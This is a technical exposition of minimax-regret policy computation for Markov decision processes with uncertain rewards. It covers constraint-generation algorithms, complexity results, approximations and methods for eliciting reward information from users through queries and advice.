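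In the example, the program can set the indicators in three ways when f is Safe. If the rival takes A, regret is highest under hypothesis 1, at 12 − 5 = 7. If the rival takes B, regret is highest under hypothesis 2, at 1. If the rival takes Safe, regret is 0. The program returns the largest of these, 7. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 indicators and 5¹⁰ possible rivals, nearly ten million, and each further state multiplies the number of rivals by five. Solvers don't check every rival, but they may have to search a large share of them.

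The constant M has to be large enough never to rule out a valid solution, but a needlessly large M makes the program harder to solve. Regan and Boutilier compute it from two ordinary MDPs. The first sets every reward to its own highest feasible value, which gives an upper bound on V(s). The second sets every reward to its own lowest feasible value, which gives a lower bound on Q(s, a). M(s, a) is the upper bound minus the lower bound. R need not contain either of these reward functions, because they serve only as bounds. In the example, V is at most 12, and Q is at least 5 for Safe, 4.6 for A and 4.5 for B, so M is 7 for Safe, 7.4 for A and 7.5 for B.

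The master problem needs only r and the rival's return, Σ p₀(s) V(s), which equals r·g, so the procedure does not have to compute the rival's occupancy frequencies.

### The linear relaxation

To save time, Regan and Boutilier also tried dropping the requirement that the indicators be whole numbers. The subproblem is then an ordinary linear program, known as the linear relaxation of the original.

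With fractional indicators, the relaxed program's V(s) can exceed every Q-value by part of M. Because Q depends on V at the next step, the excess builds up over time, so V is not the value of any real policy. When f is Safe in the example, V is about 54.3 in the relaxed program, although no policy can earn more than 12 under any hypothesis in R. If M were 100 for every action, V would be about 672.

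But the relaxed program still selects a reward function r from R, so Regan and Boutilier discard V, keep r, and solve the ordinary MDP with rewards r to find the best rival and its true return. In the example, the relaxed program selects hypothesis 1 when f is Safe, and solving that MDP gives a return of 12 and the correct max regret of 7. The relaxed program also selects a worst hypothesis in the other two iterations, so the procedure again ends with the optimal mixture.

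The selected reward function may not be the worst one for f. If it isn't, f could still suffer the computed regret, but another member of R would cause more. The master value is still a valid lower bound on minimax regret, because every constraint in the master problem belongs to the original problem. But the computed regret of f may be too low, so it no longer gives a guaranteed upper bound. The procedure can therefore stop while f still violates a constraint that the relaxed program failed to find, and Regan and Boutilier warn that it may no longer converge to the optimal policy.

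A planner who uses the relaxation throughout gets a value for δ but cannot guarantee that no policy will outperform f by more than δ, and this guarantee is the main attraction of minimax regret. The uncorrected objective of the relaxed program is a valid upper bound on max regret, but it can be very loose. For Safe it is about 49.3, seven times the true max regret. For a small MDP, it is better to use the relaxation until the procedure stops and then solve the exact subproblem once, for the final policy.

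Regan and Boutilier could accept the loss because they wanted minimax regret mainly to decide which rewards to ask a user about, and an approximate solution can lead to the same questions as an exact one.

### Running times and errors

Regan and Boutilier tested the procedure on randomly generated MDPs with five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. From each state, each action could lead to about log n states, where n is the total number of states, and the process was equally likely to start in any state. They drew a true reward for each state-action pair from a fixed interval and then put random bounds on it, so that R was a box. They solved the programs with the commercial package CPLEX 11 on a server with two quad-core processors.

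On 20 such MDPs with ten states, the gap between the two bounds shrank very quickly in the early iterations. Boutilier and colleagues had found the same early progress in one-shot problems. The plot of the gap against time covers about eight seconds. The procedure needed relatively few constraints and spent nearly all its time on the integer program. In one run of the car-rental problem, the first ten constraints took 1.7 seconds and all 57 took 24.6 seconds.

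The total time for an exact solution grew faster than linearly with the number of states. Regan and Boutilier tested sizes up to about ten states and concluded that exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs. The relaxation was far faster. With it, each minimax-regret computation took less than three seconds on their problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, which has 90 states and ten actions. The exact subproblem there would have 900 binary variables. For comparison, they also adapted McMahan and colleagues' algorithm for maximin. It was significantly faster than exact minimax regret, as they expected, because it solves only linear programs.

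They compared the relaxation's accuracy with that of the exact method on MDPs with three to ten states, averaging over 100 runs. When they used the relaxation to generate constraints, the relative error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. The error in the max regret of a given policy was also small and did not grow with the number of states.

These results are encouraging but narrow. Exact solutions were available only for small MDPs, so the measurements are weak evidence of the error on a problem with 90 states. All the test MDPs had independent bounds on each reward, whereas constraints that link rewards, such as a user's comparisons between outcomes, give R a different shape. An average error also fits poorly with a worst-case rule, because some instances could be much further off than the average. If the relaxation gives a minimax regret of 3 and the error is 10%, the true figure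 is about 3.3. A small error in minimax regret also does not show that the policy is nearly optimal, since the policy's max regret could be higher than both the relaxation's figure and the true minimax regret.

The computation times depend on the solvers and hardware of 2009 as well as on the algorithm. They were also measured before any answers from a user had narrowed the set R, when the problem is hardest. Regan and Boutilier report that computation generally gets faster as R shrinks.

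### What later work kept

The master problem and the loop around it have stayed in use longer than the integer program. In 2010, Regan and Boutilier called that program the major computational bottleneck and replaced it with many small linear programs, which took roughly a tenth of the time on random MDPs with up to seven states. The problem is NP-hard, so better algorithms cannot remove the difficulty altogether.

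For a finite list of MDPs, the subproblem is easy, but the master problem becomes hard if the planner must choose a deterministic policy, because it then needs its own whole-number variables. For this case, Lutz and colleagues search the planner's policies directly. Their algorithm restricts the allowed actions state by state and discards a group of policies when a lower bound shows that none of them can beat the best one found so far. For a single policy, it proved its answer optimal substantially more often than existing methods.

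Other researchers use the same loop for different kinds of uncertainty. In *Bounded-Error Policy Optimization for Mixed Discrete-Continuous MDPs via Constraint Generation*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) assume the rewards are known and look for a simple policy that does well from every starting state, in problems such as managing a reservoir. Their subproblem looks for the starting state and sequence of actions that most outperform the current policy. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because states and actions can vary continuously, but each pass gives a bound on the policy's error. The starting state and actions it finds also show where the policy fails and what would have worked better there.

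The loop is simplest when the uncertainty has a single dimension. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) applies it to a seller who must order stock before knowing demand, with one unknown probability that can take values on a grid between 0 and 1. The subproblem computes the regret at every grid point and picks the largest, and the loop stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance. Checking every grid point is infeasible for an IRMDP with 50 independent rewards, since a grid with only ten values per reward would have 10⁵⁰ points.

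## Why computing the policy is hard, and when it is not

The 2009 algorithm spends nearly all its time looking for the worst reward function for a policy it already has. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) showed that computing minimax regret is NP-hard for MDPs with uncertain rewards, so no algorithm is likely to be efficient in general, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many that have resisted decades of attempts. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009), contains the full proofs.

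Computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard in the worst case, but several versions of the problem are easy. The difficulty depends largely on how the reward set is represented and whether the policy may randomize.

### Choosing the policy is the easier half

For a given reward function r and rival g, the loss r·g − r·f is linear in f. The max regret of f is the largest of these losses, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Mixing two policies therefore gives a max regret no higher than the weighted average of their max regrets. In the three-policy example, A has a max regret of 5 and Safe has one of 7, so a mixture with weight 6/11 on A and 5/11 on Safe has a max regret of at most 5.91, and its actual max regret is 3.18.

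Any local minimum of a convex function on a polytope is also a global minimum, so a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Xu uses this in a simple descent method. It starts with any policy, finds the reward function r that gives that policy its largest regret, and moves the occupancy frequencies a small step in the direction of r, which raises the return under r. If the step leads outside F, the method moves to the nearest point in F. It then repeats the process with a smaller step.

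Finding r is the only part of this that takes much computation. The thesis finds it with a mixed-integer program very similar to the one that Regan and Boutilier developed independently.

### The worst reward function is at a corner

For a fixed policy, regret is also convex in r. But the adversary maximizes regret, and a convex function can have many local maxima at the corners of a polytope.

The regret of Safe shows this. If hypothesis 1 has weight w and hypothesis 2 has weight 1 − w, then A returns 1 + 11w, B returns 6 − 6w and Safe returns 5. The regret of Safe is 1 at w = 0, falls to 0 at w = 1/6, stays there until w = 4/11, and rises to 7 at w = 1. The alternating search described earlier got stuck at the local maximum at w = 0.

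When the possible rewards form a line segment, it is enough to check both ends. But a box with 50 uncertain rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, and a computer that solved a million MDPs per second would need about 36 years to try them all.

If the rival g is fixed as well, the worst rewards in the box are easy to find. The loss is the sum of r(s, a)[g(s, a) − f(s, a)] over all states and actions, and the adversary can set each reward separately. To maximize the loss, it chooses the upper bound wherever g(s, a) is greater than f(s, a) and the lower bound everywhere else, which takes 50 comparisons for 50 rewards.

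Choosing the rival is therefore the hard part. Only deterministic rivals matter, because every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy. A computer can check them one by one in an MDP with ten states and five actions, but with thirty states there are about 10²¹ of them. Choosing the rival is manageable again if only a few policies are optimal for at least one reward function in R, one of the favourable cases Xu identifies.

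### The reduction from integer programming

In their proof, Xu and Mannor rewrite a known hard problem as a question about regret. The known problem is to decide whether a list of linear inequalities, Hx ≤ t, has a solution in which each of the n variables is 0 or 1. If fractions were allowed, this would be an easy linear program.

The corresponding MDP offers the agent an action b₀ with a reward of −1. The alternative leads to n states, one for each variable. In state i, the agent chooses between an action with reward −xᵢ and one with reward −(1 − xᵢ), where xᵢ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The feasible reward set contains the rewards for every x that satisfies Hx ≤ t, so it is a polytope.

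The question is whether always choosing b₀ has a max regret of at least 1. This policy returns −1 under every hypothesis. No reward is positive, so its regret reaches 1 only if another policy earns exactly 0 under some hypothesis. That policy needs an action with a reward of 0 in each of the n states, which requires every xᵢ to be 0 or 1. The answer is therefore yes exactly when the inequalities have a solution in which every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

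Suppose there are two variables, the alternative to b₀ leads to either state with equal probability, and there is no discounting. If the constraint is x₁ + x₂ = 1, then x = (1, 0) is allowed, a rival can earn 0, and the max regret is 1. If the constraint is x₁ + x₂ = ½, every solution is fractional, such as (½, 0). The best rival earns −¼ under all of them, so the max regret is ¾. An algorithm that can distinguish a max regret of 1 from ¾ can therefore determine whether the constraint has a whole-number solution.

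Xu also shows that a yes answer is easy to check, because one reward function and one rival policy are enough to prove it. This puts the question in NP, and since it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

The theorem is about evaluating the max regret of a given policy, although the paper summarizes it as a result about finding the best policy. It also relies on rewards that are tightly linked to one another, so it does not cover the case where each reward has its own lower and upper bound.

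### Separate bounds on each reward

An older result comes closer to that case. Averbakh and Lebedev (2005), in *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming*, studied linear programs in which each coefficient of the objective lies in its own interval. Finding the minimax-regret solution is strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard even if all the numbers are small. Computing the maximum regret of one given solution is also strongly NP-hard, as Gabrel, Murat and Remli (2007) note in *Linear Programming with interval right handsides*.

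An MDP can be written as a linear program over occupancy frequencies, so an IRMDP whose rewards lie in a box is a problem of this type. But occupancy frequencies satisfy special constraints, which might have made the IRMDP easier to solve than the general case.

The problem remains hard for MDPs when the reward set is a box, as shown by a reduction from maximum cut, a standard NP-hard problem. Maximum cut asks for a division of the n points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The reduction to an IRMDP gives every link a direction and creates one state for each point and one for each link. The process starts at a random point, where the agent chooses Left or Right. Left leads to each outgoing link with probability 1/n, and Right leads to each incoming link with probability 1/n. Otherwise the process ends, as it also does after visiting a link.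 Each link has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, and all other rewards are zero.

Let f be the policy that tosses a fair coin at every point, and let the rival assign each point to Left or Right. For a link from i to j, there are three possibilities:

- If i is Left and j is Right, the rival visits the link twice as often as f, and the adversary sets its reward to 1.
- If i is Right and j is Left, the rival never visits the link, and the adversary sets its reward to −1.
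- If i and j are on the same side, both policies visit the link equally often, and its reward makes no difference.

Every link between the groups adds γ/n² to the regret, so the max regret of f is γ/n² times the size of the maximum cut. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can run between the groups, so with γ = 0.9 the max regret is 0.2.

Finding the best policy is trivial in this MDP. Swapping Left and Right doesn't change a policy's max regret, so by convexity, choosing between them with a fair coin minimizes it. But the value of δ is hard to compute, and without it the planner has no guarantee.

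The reduction works because a link can be reached from two different points. Interval bounds (boxes) are easier to handle when a deterministic rival uses each item fully or not at all. In *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Mastin, Jaillet and Chin show that if such a problem, for example finding the shortest path through a network, has an efficient algorithm, then so does its minimax-regret version with interval costs and randomized choices.

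A rival who uses an item uses it at least as much as a planner who may randomize. The adversary therefore sets that item's cost to its lower bound and the cost of every item the rival leaves out to its upper bound. The planner's loss is then linear in the rival's choices, so solving one ordinary problem finds the best rival. The same holds for an MDP with deterministic transitions in which each state can occur at only one step.

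### Versions that a linear program can solve

Maximin is easy even for a polytope with too many corners to list. For a fixed policy f, the worst return is the minimum of r·f subject to Cr ≤ d. Every linear program with an optimal solution has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. In this case,

min { r·f : Cr ≤ d } = max { −d·y : Cᵀy = −f, y ≥ 0 }

where y contains one number for each inequality. The planner wants to maximize this value over f, and the right-hand side is already a maximization, so the two combine into one linear program:

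maximize −d·y, subject to f in F, Cᵀy = −f and y ≥ 0

An earlier paper by Xu and Mannor, *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, uses this step to optimize a weighted sum of the worst-case return and the return under a best guess of the rewards. In its machine-maintenance example, minimizing the best-guess cost brings it to 16.79, with a worst-case cost of 29.28. Minimizing the worst-case cost instead lowers that cost to 25.68 but raises the best-guess cost to 18.76.

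The same step works for regret against a single baseline policy g₀. The largest loss relative to g₀ is the maximum of r·(g₀ − f), and its dual is a minimization, which combines with the planner's own:

minimize d·y, subject to f in F, Cᵀy = g₀ − f and y ≥ 0

The result is never above zero, because f can equal the baseline. A negative result means that the new policy improves on the baseline under every hypothesis. In the three-policy example, suppose the baseline tosses a fair coin between A and B, which returns 6 under one hypothesis and 3.5 under the other. The program's solution is to choose A with probability 5/22 and Safe otherwise, which returns 0.59 more than the baseline under both hypotheses. With full regret, the adversary chooses the rival g as well as the reward r, and the product r·g of these two variables prevents this use of duality.

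The product disappears if R is a finite list of K reward hypotheses. The planner first solves one ordinary MDP for each hypothesis to find its best return, V*ₖ, and then solves

minimize δ, subject to f in F and rₖ·f ≥ V*ₖ − δ for k = 1, …, K

This is the master problem of the 2009 algorithm with all its constraints present from the start. Xu gives the equivalent program for a polytope with a small number of known corners.

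In the three-policy example, the best returns are 12 and 6. Writing S, A and B for the discounted number of times the agent takes each action, the program is

minimize δ, subject to

0.5S + 1.2A ≥ 12 − δ

0.5S + 0.1A + 0.6B ≥ 6 − δ

S + A + B = 10, with S, A and B non-negative

The solution is S = 50/11, A = 60/11, B = 0 and δ = 35/11. This is the mixture found earlier, with a max regret of 3.18.

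The dual of this program shows that the minimax regret over a list is the most that learning the true rewards could be worth to an averaging planner, whatever its probabilities. Here the dual solution puts weights of 4/11 and 7/11 on the two hypotheses. An averaging planner with these probabilities expects a return of 5 from its best policy. If it could learn the true hypothesis before choosing, it would expect 90/11, or about 8.18, so the information is worth about 3.18, which equals the minimax regret. No other probabilities make the information worth more. At even odds, for example, it is worth 2.5.

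### Requiring a deterministic policy

All of these linear programs allow the planner to randomize. Remembering past states and actions would not lower the minimax regret, since Xu shows that some memoryless randomized policy always achieves it. But ruling out randomization can make an easy problem computationally hard, even with two hypotheses and known transitions.

Suppose the agent passes through three states with prizes of 7, 4 and 1, and there is no discounting. In each state, one action earns the prize only under hypothesis 1, and the other only under hypothesis 2. The best return is 12 under either hypothesis. A deterministic policy has to split the prizes between the hypotheses, and the most even split is 7 and 5, which gives a max regret of 7. A policy that tosses a fair coin in each state has an expected return of 6 under both hypotheses, so its max regret is 6.

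With many states, a deterministic planner must divide a long list of numbers into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A planner who can randomize avoids it by assigning each number to a group with a fair coin toss, which makes the expected totals equal.

Computing a maximin policy can become hard in the same way. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model that limits how many states can deviate from their expected rewards and transitions. Earlier work showed that an optimal randomized policy can be computed efficiently in this model if only rewards are uncertain. However, computing an optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one final reward can deviate.

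Uncertain transitions make the problem harder still. Lutz and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for deterministic policies on a finite list of MDPs. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows that even checking a given policy's max regret is hard.

The table lists the cases with known transitions.

| Task | Reward set | Policies | Difficulty |
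|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize average return | Any, with known mean rewards | Either kind | One ordinary MDP |
| Maximin | Polytope given by inequalities | Randomized | One linear program |
| Minimize regret against one baseline | Polytope given by inequalities | Randomized | One linear program |
| Minimax regret | List of K hypotheses, or polytope with K known corners | Randomized | K ordinary MDPs and one linear program |
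| Minimax regret | List of two hypotheses | Deterministic | NP-hard |
| Minimax regret | Box, with deterministic transitions and each state possible at only one step | Randomized | Efficient |
| Compute the minimax regret δ | Box, with random transitions | Randomized | NP-hard |
| Compute the max regret of a given policy | Polytope given by inequalities | Either kind | NP-hard |

The same set R can appear in both an easy row and a hard one, depending on how it is described. A box with 50 uncertain rewards takes only 100 inequalities to describe, but computing δ from them is hard. If the input is a list of the box's corners, the linear program is efficient relative to the list's length, but the list has 2⁵⁰ entries.

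A list of scenarios is easier to handle than a box for linear programs, but it can be harder for other problems. Mastin and colleagues point to the problem of choosing a fixed number of items at the lowest total cost, without randomizing. Its minimax-regret version has an efficient algorithm for interval costs but is NP-hard for a list of only two cost scenarios.

### Using the midpoint of each interval

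A rough approximation may be easy to compute even when exact minimax regret is hard. When the reward set is a box, the planner can set every reward to the midpoint of its interval and solve the resulting MDP. The max regret of this policy is at most twice the minimax regret. Mastin and colleagues credit a similar result for combinatorial problems to Kasperski and Zieliński, and a short argument extends it to MDPs.

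Let c be the midpoint rewards, m the policy that is optimal for c, and f a minimax-regret policy. Every reward function r in the box has a mirror image r′ = 2c − r, which is also in the box. The loss of m against a rival g is

r·(g − m) = r·(g − f) + 2c·(f − m) + r′·(m − f)

The first term is at most the max regret of f. The second is at most zero, because m is optimal for c. The third is how much m beats f under r′, so it is also at most the max regret of f.

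An example from Xu shows that the factor of two can't be improved. One action has a reward between 0 and 3, and the other has a reward between 1 and 2, so both midpoints are 1.5. Either action alone has a max regret of 2, while choosing between them with a fair coin has a max regret of 1. Maximin selects the second action, so it doesn't help here.

An averaging planner whose probabilities are symmetric around the midpoints also chooses m, so its max regret on a box is at most twice the minimum. But this bound does not determine the size of δ. The argument also needs a symmetric set, so it no longer applies once a user's comparisons between outcomes have removed part of the box.

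### Trading off the mean and variance of regret

Xu and Mannor also propose a criterion that is easier to compute but requires a probability distribution over the rewards. Regret is then a random quantity, and the planner minimizes

λ × (mean regret) + (1 − λ) × (variance of regret)

for a chosen λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is ordinary averaging. For any λ, it is a convex quadratic program in the occupancy frequencies, which standard software solves efficiently. The adversary is gone, so the planner needs only certain averages that involve the rewards and the best return for each reward function.

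In the three-policy example with even odds on the two hypotheses, averaging selects A. Setting λ = ½ selects A with probability 0.57 and Safe otherwise, which is close to the minimax-regret mixture, where A has probability 0.545. The λ = ½ mixture has regrets of about 3.01 and 3.28 under the two hypotheses.

The planner can estimate the averages by sampling reward functions and solving one MDP for each. Xu proves that the error shrinks as the sample grows, but the bound on the error is very loose. For 50 state-action pairs, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it requires about 390 million samples to be 95% sure of coming within 0.2 of the best achievable value, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

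Using variance is a more serious weakness, because it penalizes unusually low regret as well as unusually high regret. Suppose one policy has a regret of 3 under both hypotheses, and another has a regret of 1 under the first and 3 under the second. The second policy is better under the first hypothesis and equally good under the second. But if the two hypotheses are equally likely, the criterion ranks the first policy higher whenever λ is below ½.

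## Choosing which reward questions to ask, 2009 to 2026

Lowering the minimax regret requires more information about the rewards, and the most direct source is the person who wants the task done. Regan and Boutilier designed their 2009 algorithm as part of a procedure for questioning that person. Because answering takes effort, the procedure should ask few questions and focus on rewards that could change the choice of policy.

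### The loop and its questions

The procedure follows the earlier work on recommending products and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the minimax-regret policy f for the current set R, together with the rival policy g that inflicts its max regret.
2. If that max regret is tolerable, stop and use f.
3. Otherwise, use the solution to select a question and put it to the user.
4. Add the answer to R as a constraint and return to step 1.

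Each answer can remove reward functions from R but never adds any, so the minimax regret never rises.

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" A yes raises the lower bound on that reward to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. Either answer adds a linear constraint, so R remains a polytope and the 2009 algorithm still applies.

As with the flats, the program can recast the question as a standard gamble, in which the user chooses between taking action a in state s and entering a lottery over the best and worst rewards. In an MDP, though, the user must also judge that single step separately from what usually follows it, which is hard. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, a paper on a rival method, also warns that bound queries can be hard to answer.

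### Two rules for selecting a reward

The gap of a reward is its upper bound minus its lower bound. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for selecting the reward to ask about, and both set b to the midpoint of its interval. Halve the largest gap (HLG) selects the reward with the largest gap and ignores the policies. Current solution (CS) also considers how often the current policy or its rival collects the reward, and selects the state-action pair with the highest score:

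CS score = gap(s, a) × max{ f(s, a), g(s, a) }

The score is the most that uncertainty about this one reward can change the return of either policy.

Suppose an agent chooses once, at the start, between two policies, P and Q. Three state-action pairs have uncertain rewards, and all other rewards are zero.

| Reward | Interval | Gap | Visits by P | Visits by Q | CS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
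| r₁ | 0 to 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| r₂ | 0 to 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| r₃ | 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Q beats P by at most 12, when r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 6, while P beats Q by as much as 24, when r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 0. A planner restricted to deterministic policies therefore picks P, with Q as the rival. HLG selects r₃ for its gap of 10, and CS selects r₁ for its score of 24.

If the planner may randomize, the best mixture puts probability 2/3 on P and has a max regret of 8. CS still selects r₁. The next table gives the minimax regret after each possible answer, with randomization allowed.

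| Question | Minimax regret after yes | Minimax regret after no |
|---|---|---|
| Is r₁ at least 2? | 0 | 6 |
| Is r₂ at least 3? | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Is r₃ at least 5? | 8 | 8 |

The question about r₃ is useless because P and Q visit that pair equally often, so its reward adds the same amount to both returns. If the answer to the question about r₁ is yes, P is at least as good as Q, because P earns at least 12 from r₁ and Q earns at most 12 from r₂.

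CS can also go wrong. If P and Q each visited the third pair three times instead of half a time, that pair's score would be 30 and CS would select the useless question. The midpoint isn't always the best value of b either. Asking whether r₁ is at least 1 leaves a minimax regret of 4.8 or 4, depending on the answer, while the midpoint question can leave 6. A program could find the best question by computing the minimax regret after every possible answer, but with 50 rewards, even trying only the midpoints would mean solving 100 hard problems before each question. CS needs only f and g, which the program has already computed.

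### The 2009 experiments

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules with simulated answers. On 20 random MDPs with 50 uncertain rewards each, minimax regret with CS reached zero regret in fewer than 100 questions on average, or about two per reward. The program had then found an optimal policy, although 67.8% of the total length of the intervals was still unresolved. HLG left only 15.6% unresolved, but much of the uncertainty it removed had no bearing on the choice of policy.

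In the two-server task, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. When the program used maximin to choose its policies, CS asked questions about 68% of the pairs, which takes at least 612 questions.

When R is a box, maximin ignores the upper bounds, so an answer of "no" leaves the planner's problem unchanged. In the example with P and Q, learning that r₁ is below 2 doesn't help a maximin planner. For a regret planner, it halves the maximum amount by which P can beat Q.

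The server result is weaker evidence than the result on random MDPs because Regan and Boutilier used the linear relaxation for it, so the true minimax regret may have been higher than they reported. In both tests, the simulated users answered every question correctly and never tired of answering.

### Asking about one feature at a time

Many rewards depend on a few features of the situation. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, developed questions for rewards that are sums of terms, each depending on one feature. They tested the method on computer systems that manage their own resources and on assistive technology. With additive rewards, the program can ask about one feature while the others stay fixed. Boutilier (2009) gives the example of a car's 280-horsepower engine that is worth more than 0.4 on a scale from the worst engine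 to the best.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, from the same year, Regan and Boutilier describe a system that helps a person with dementia through a daily task such as washing their hands. At each point the system can wait, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. Its reward is

r = r_goal + r_progress + r_delay + r_prompt

where the terms stand for finishing the task, completing a step, the time spent on the current step and the intrusiveness of the prompt. The test version had 14 steps and 3,012 state-action pairs, but a caregiver would have to supply only 12 numbers.

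In the test, about 12 bound queries reduced the upper bound on minimax regret to 20% of its initial value, and about 60 were enough to find the optimal policy. The first dozen therefore lowered the bound much more per query than the rest. If the program spread the 60 queries evenly, each of the 12 numbers got five and its interval shrank to about 3% of its original length, so finding the exact optimum came close to learning the rewards outright. Each number affects many states, so probably fewer of them are irrelevant than in the random MDPs.

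The program had to respond within about a second, so it worked with a small sample of the policies that might be optimal. It improved the sample while the user answered each question, which was assumed to take ten seconds. In a version with a fixed sample, regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at about 18% of its initial level, because further answers could not make up for the missing policies.

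A sum of separate terms can represent only some preferences. According to Boutilier (2011), in *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides*, it is valid only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same odds. Suppose one coin toss leads to either a finished task with an intrusive prompt or an unfinished task with no prompt, and another leads to either a finished task with no prompt or an unfinished task with an intrusive prompt. Both give even odds of finishing and of an intrusive prompt. A caregiver who thinks intrusive prompts are justified only when they work will prefer the first toss, and no sum of separate terms can represent that preference.

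### Comparisons and advice

Some researchers replaced bound queries with questions that involve no numbers. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), assume the user can rank the rewards from worst to best but cannot say how far apart they are. The program runs value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves an estimate of each state's value. For each action, it keeps a list of how many rewards of each kind to expect, rather than a single number. It asks the user which of two lists is better when the ranking and earlier answers do not settle the comparison.

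A typical question is whether the user would rather receive the best and the worst reward once each or the middle reward twice. If the worst is worth 0 and the best 1, preferring the first option means the middle reward is worth at most ½, which is the same information a bound query gives. But the lists contain discounted expected counts, so a real question could involve 0.81 of one reward and 2.3 of another, which is harder to imagine.

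Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP. *Reducing the Number of Queries* lowers this number further in three ways. The program waits until it has the lists for all actions, since one action may beat two others, which then need no comparison. It prioritizes questions that settle many comparisons or rule out many reward functions, whatever the user answers. In early rounds, it also discards an action if its pairwise max regret test shows that the action could beat its competitor by only a small amount, with a limit that shrinks to zero as the program continues. Without this test, the program may ask about a difference too small for the user to care about.

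Users can also volunteer information. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) place *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* in the same line of work as the bound queries of 2009 and the approximate regret-based elicitation of Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Zucker (2015). The agent shows the user its minimax-regret policy, and the user points to a state and gives the best action there. Setting the yes-or-no variable for that action to 1 adds this advice to the 2009 integer program. The user can also name the next state they hope to reach. For example, a navigation device told to take a scenic road might obey but leave the road at the first opportunity. If the driver adds that the aim is to see a canyon, the device has a reason to stay on the road until it reaches the canyon.

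Benavent and Zanuttini simulated users on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, two thirds of which had an unknown reward between −1,000 and 1,000. They measured the max regret over R and the actual regret under the user's true rewards. Over ten rounds, bound queries reduced max regret effectively, while advice did worse on this measure than no advice. Valid constraints cannot raise minimax regret, so this last result probably reflects how they set up the measurement. Advice did far better under the true rewards and quickly brought the policy closer to the one the user wanted.

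The two results are compatible because max regret is an upper limit on the loss and doesn't predict the actual loss. Advice about the best action reveals little about how bad the worst remaining hypothesis is, but it improves the policy. Bound queries are therefore better for someone who wants a guarantee, while correcting the agent may do more for someone who mainly wants a better policy. The timing of advice also mattered. On the random MDPs, fewer than ten pieces of action advice, each given in response to an updated policy, worked better than an average of 17 given all at once. But giving advice one piece at a time worked badly on a family of problems with many equally short routes to the goal.

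### How many questions, and what if an answer is wrong?

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) criticize the regret-based approach in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They point out that max regret bounds how much the current policy could lose after the questions have been asked, but gives no bound in advance on how many questions are needed to reduce that loss to a chosen level.

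For bound queries on a box, it is easy to derive a crude limit on max regret in advance. If no gap is larger than Δ, the policy that is optimal for the midpoint rewards has a max regret of at most Δ/(1 − γ). With 50 rewards and equal gaps, HLG halves every gap once per 50 questions, so 250 questions reduce Δ, and therefore this limit, by a factor of 32. The average results in the 2009 experiments were far better, but they don't guarantee a similar result for a particular user.

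As in one-shot problems, all of these guarantees require correct answers, and Regan and Boutilier left handling wrong answers to future work. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 answers are all correct is 37%. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, it is 0.6%.

The size of a mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. If r₁ is really 1.9 and the user says it is at least 2, the program reports that P has a max regret of zero, but P can actually lose up to 0.6. If r₁ is really 0 and the user gives the same answer, P can lose 12. People are most likely to err when a reward is close to b, where mistakes cause the smallest losses. If the user errs only when the reward is within η of b, the loss exceeds the reported max regret by at most 2η/(1 − γ). To be safe, the program could add this margin to every max regret it reports, although with γ =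 0.95 the margin is 40η.

### Comparison with the value of information

A Bayesian program can use its probabilities over reward functions to select the question with the highest expected value of information. That value is the expected return of the best policy after the user answers minus that of the best policy now. The program stops when no question is worth the user's time and effort.

In the example with P and Q, suppose r₁, r₂ and r₃ are independent and every value in each interval is equally likely. P then has an expected advantage of 6 over Q. Asking whether r₁ is at least 2 has no value, because P is expected to do as well as Q even if the answer is no. Asking whether r₁ is at least 1 is worth 0.75. The answer is no with probability ¼, in which case P is expected to earn 3 from r₁ and Q to earn 6 from r₂, so switching to Q gains 3.

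Learning every reward exactly would be worth only 1 to this Bayesian planner, although the minimax regret is 8. The planner would stop asking questions if each one reduced the total reward by more than 0.75, whereas a planner who can tolerate a loss of 5 would continue. The Bayesian decision is sensible if the probability distribution over rewards is right. But a user who cannot state 50 rewards is unlikely to be able to state a distribution over them, and the value of 1 is undefined without one.

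The Bayesian approach still has the advantage of tolerating wrong answers. But it needs a prior and a model of the user's errors, and Zilberstein and colleagues note that its computation can be demanding and that it generally gives probabilities instead of a worst-case guarantee. The choice therefore depends on whether a reliable prior exists and how harmful a rare, large loss would be. Neither approach is limited to numerical questions. For example, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) use minimax regret to choose a question about which side effects a robot is allowed to cause.

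### Learning the utility function itself

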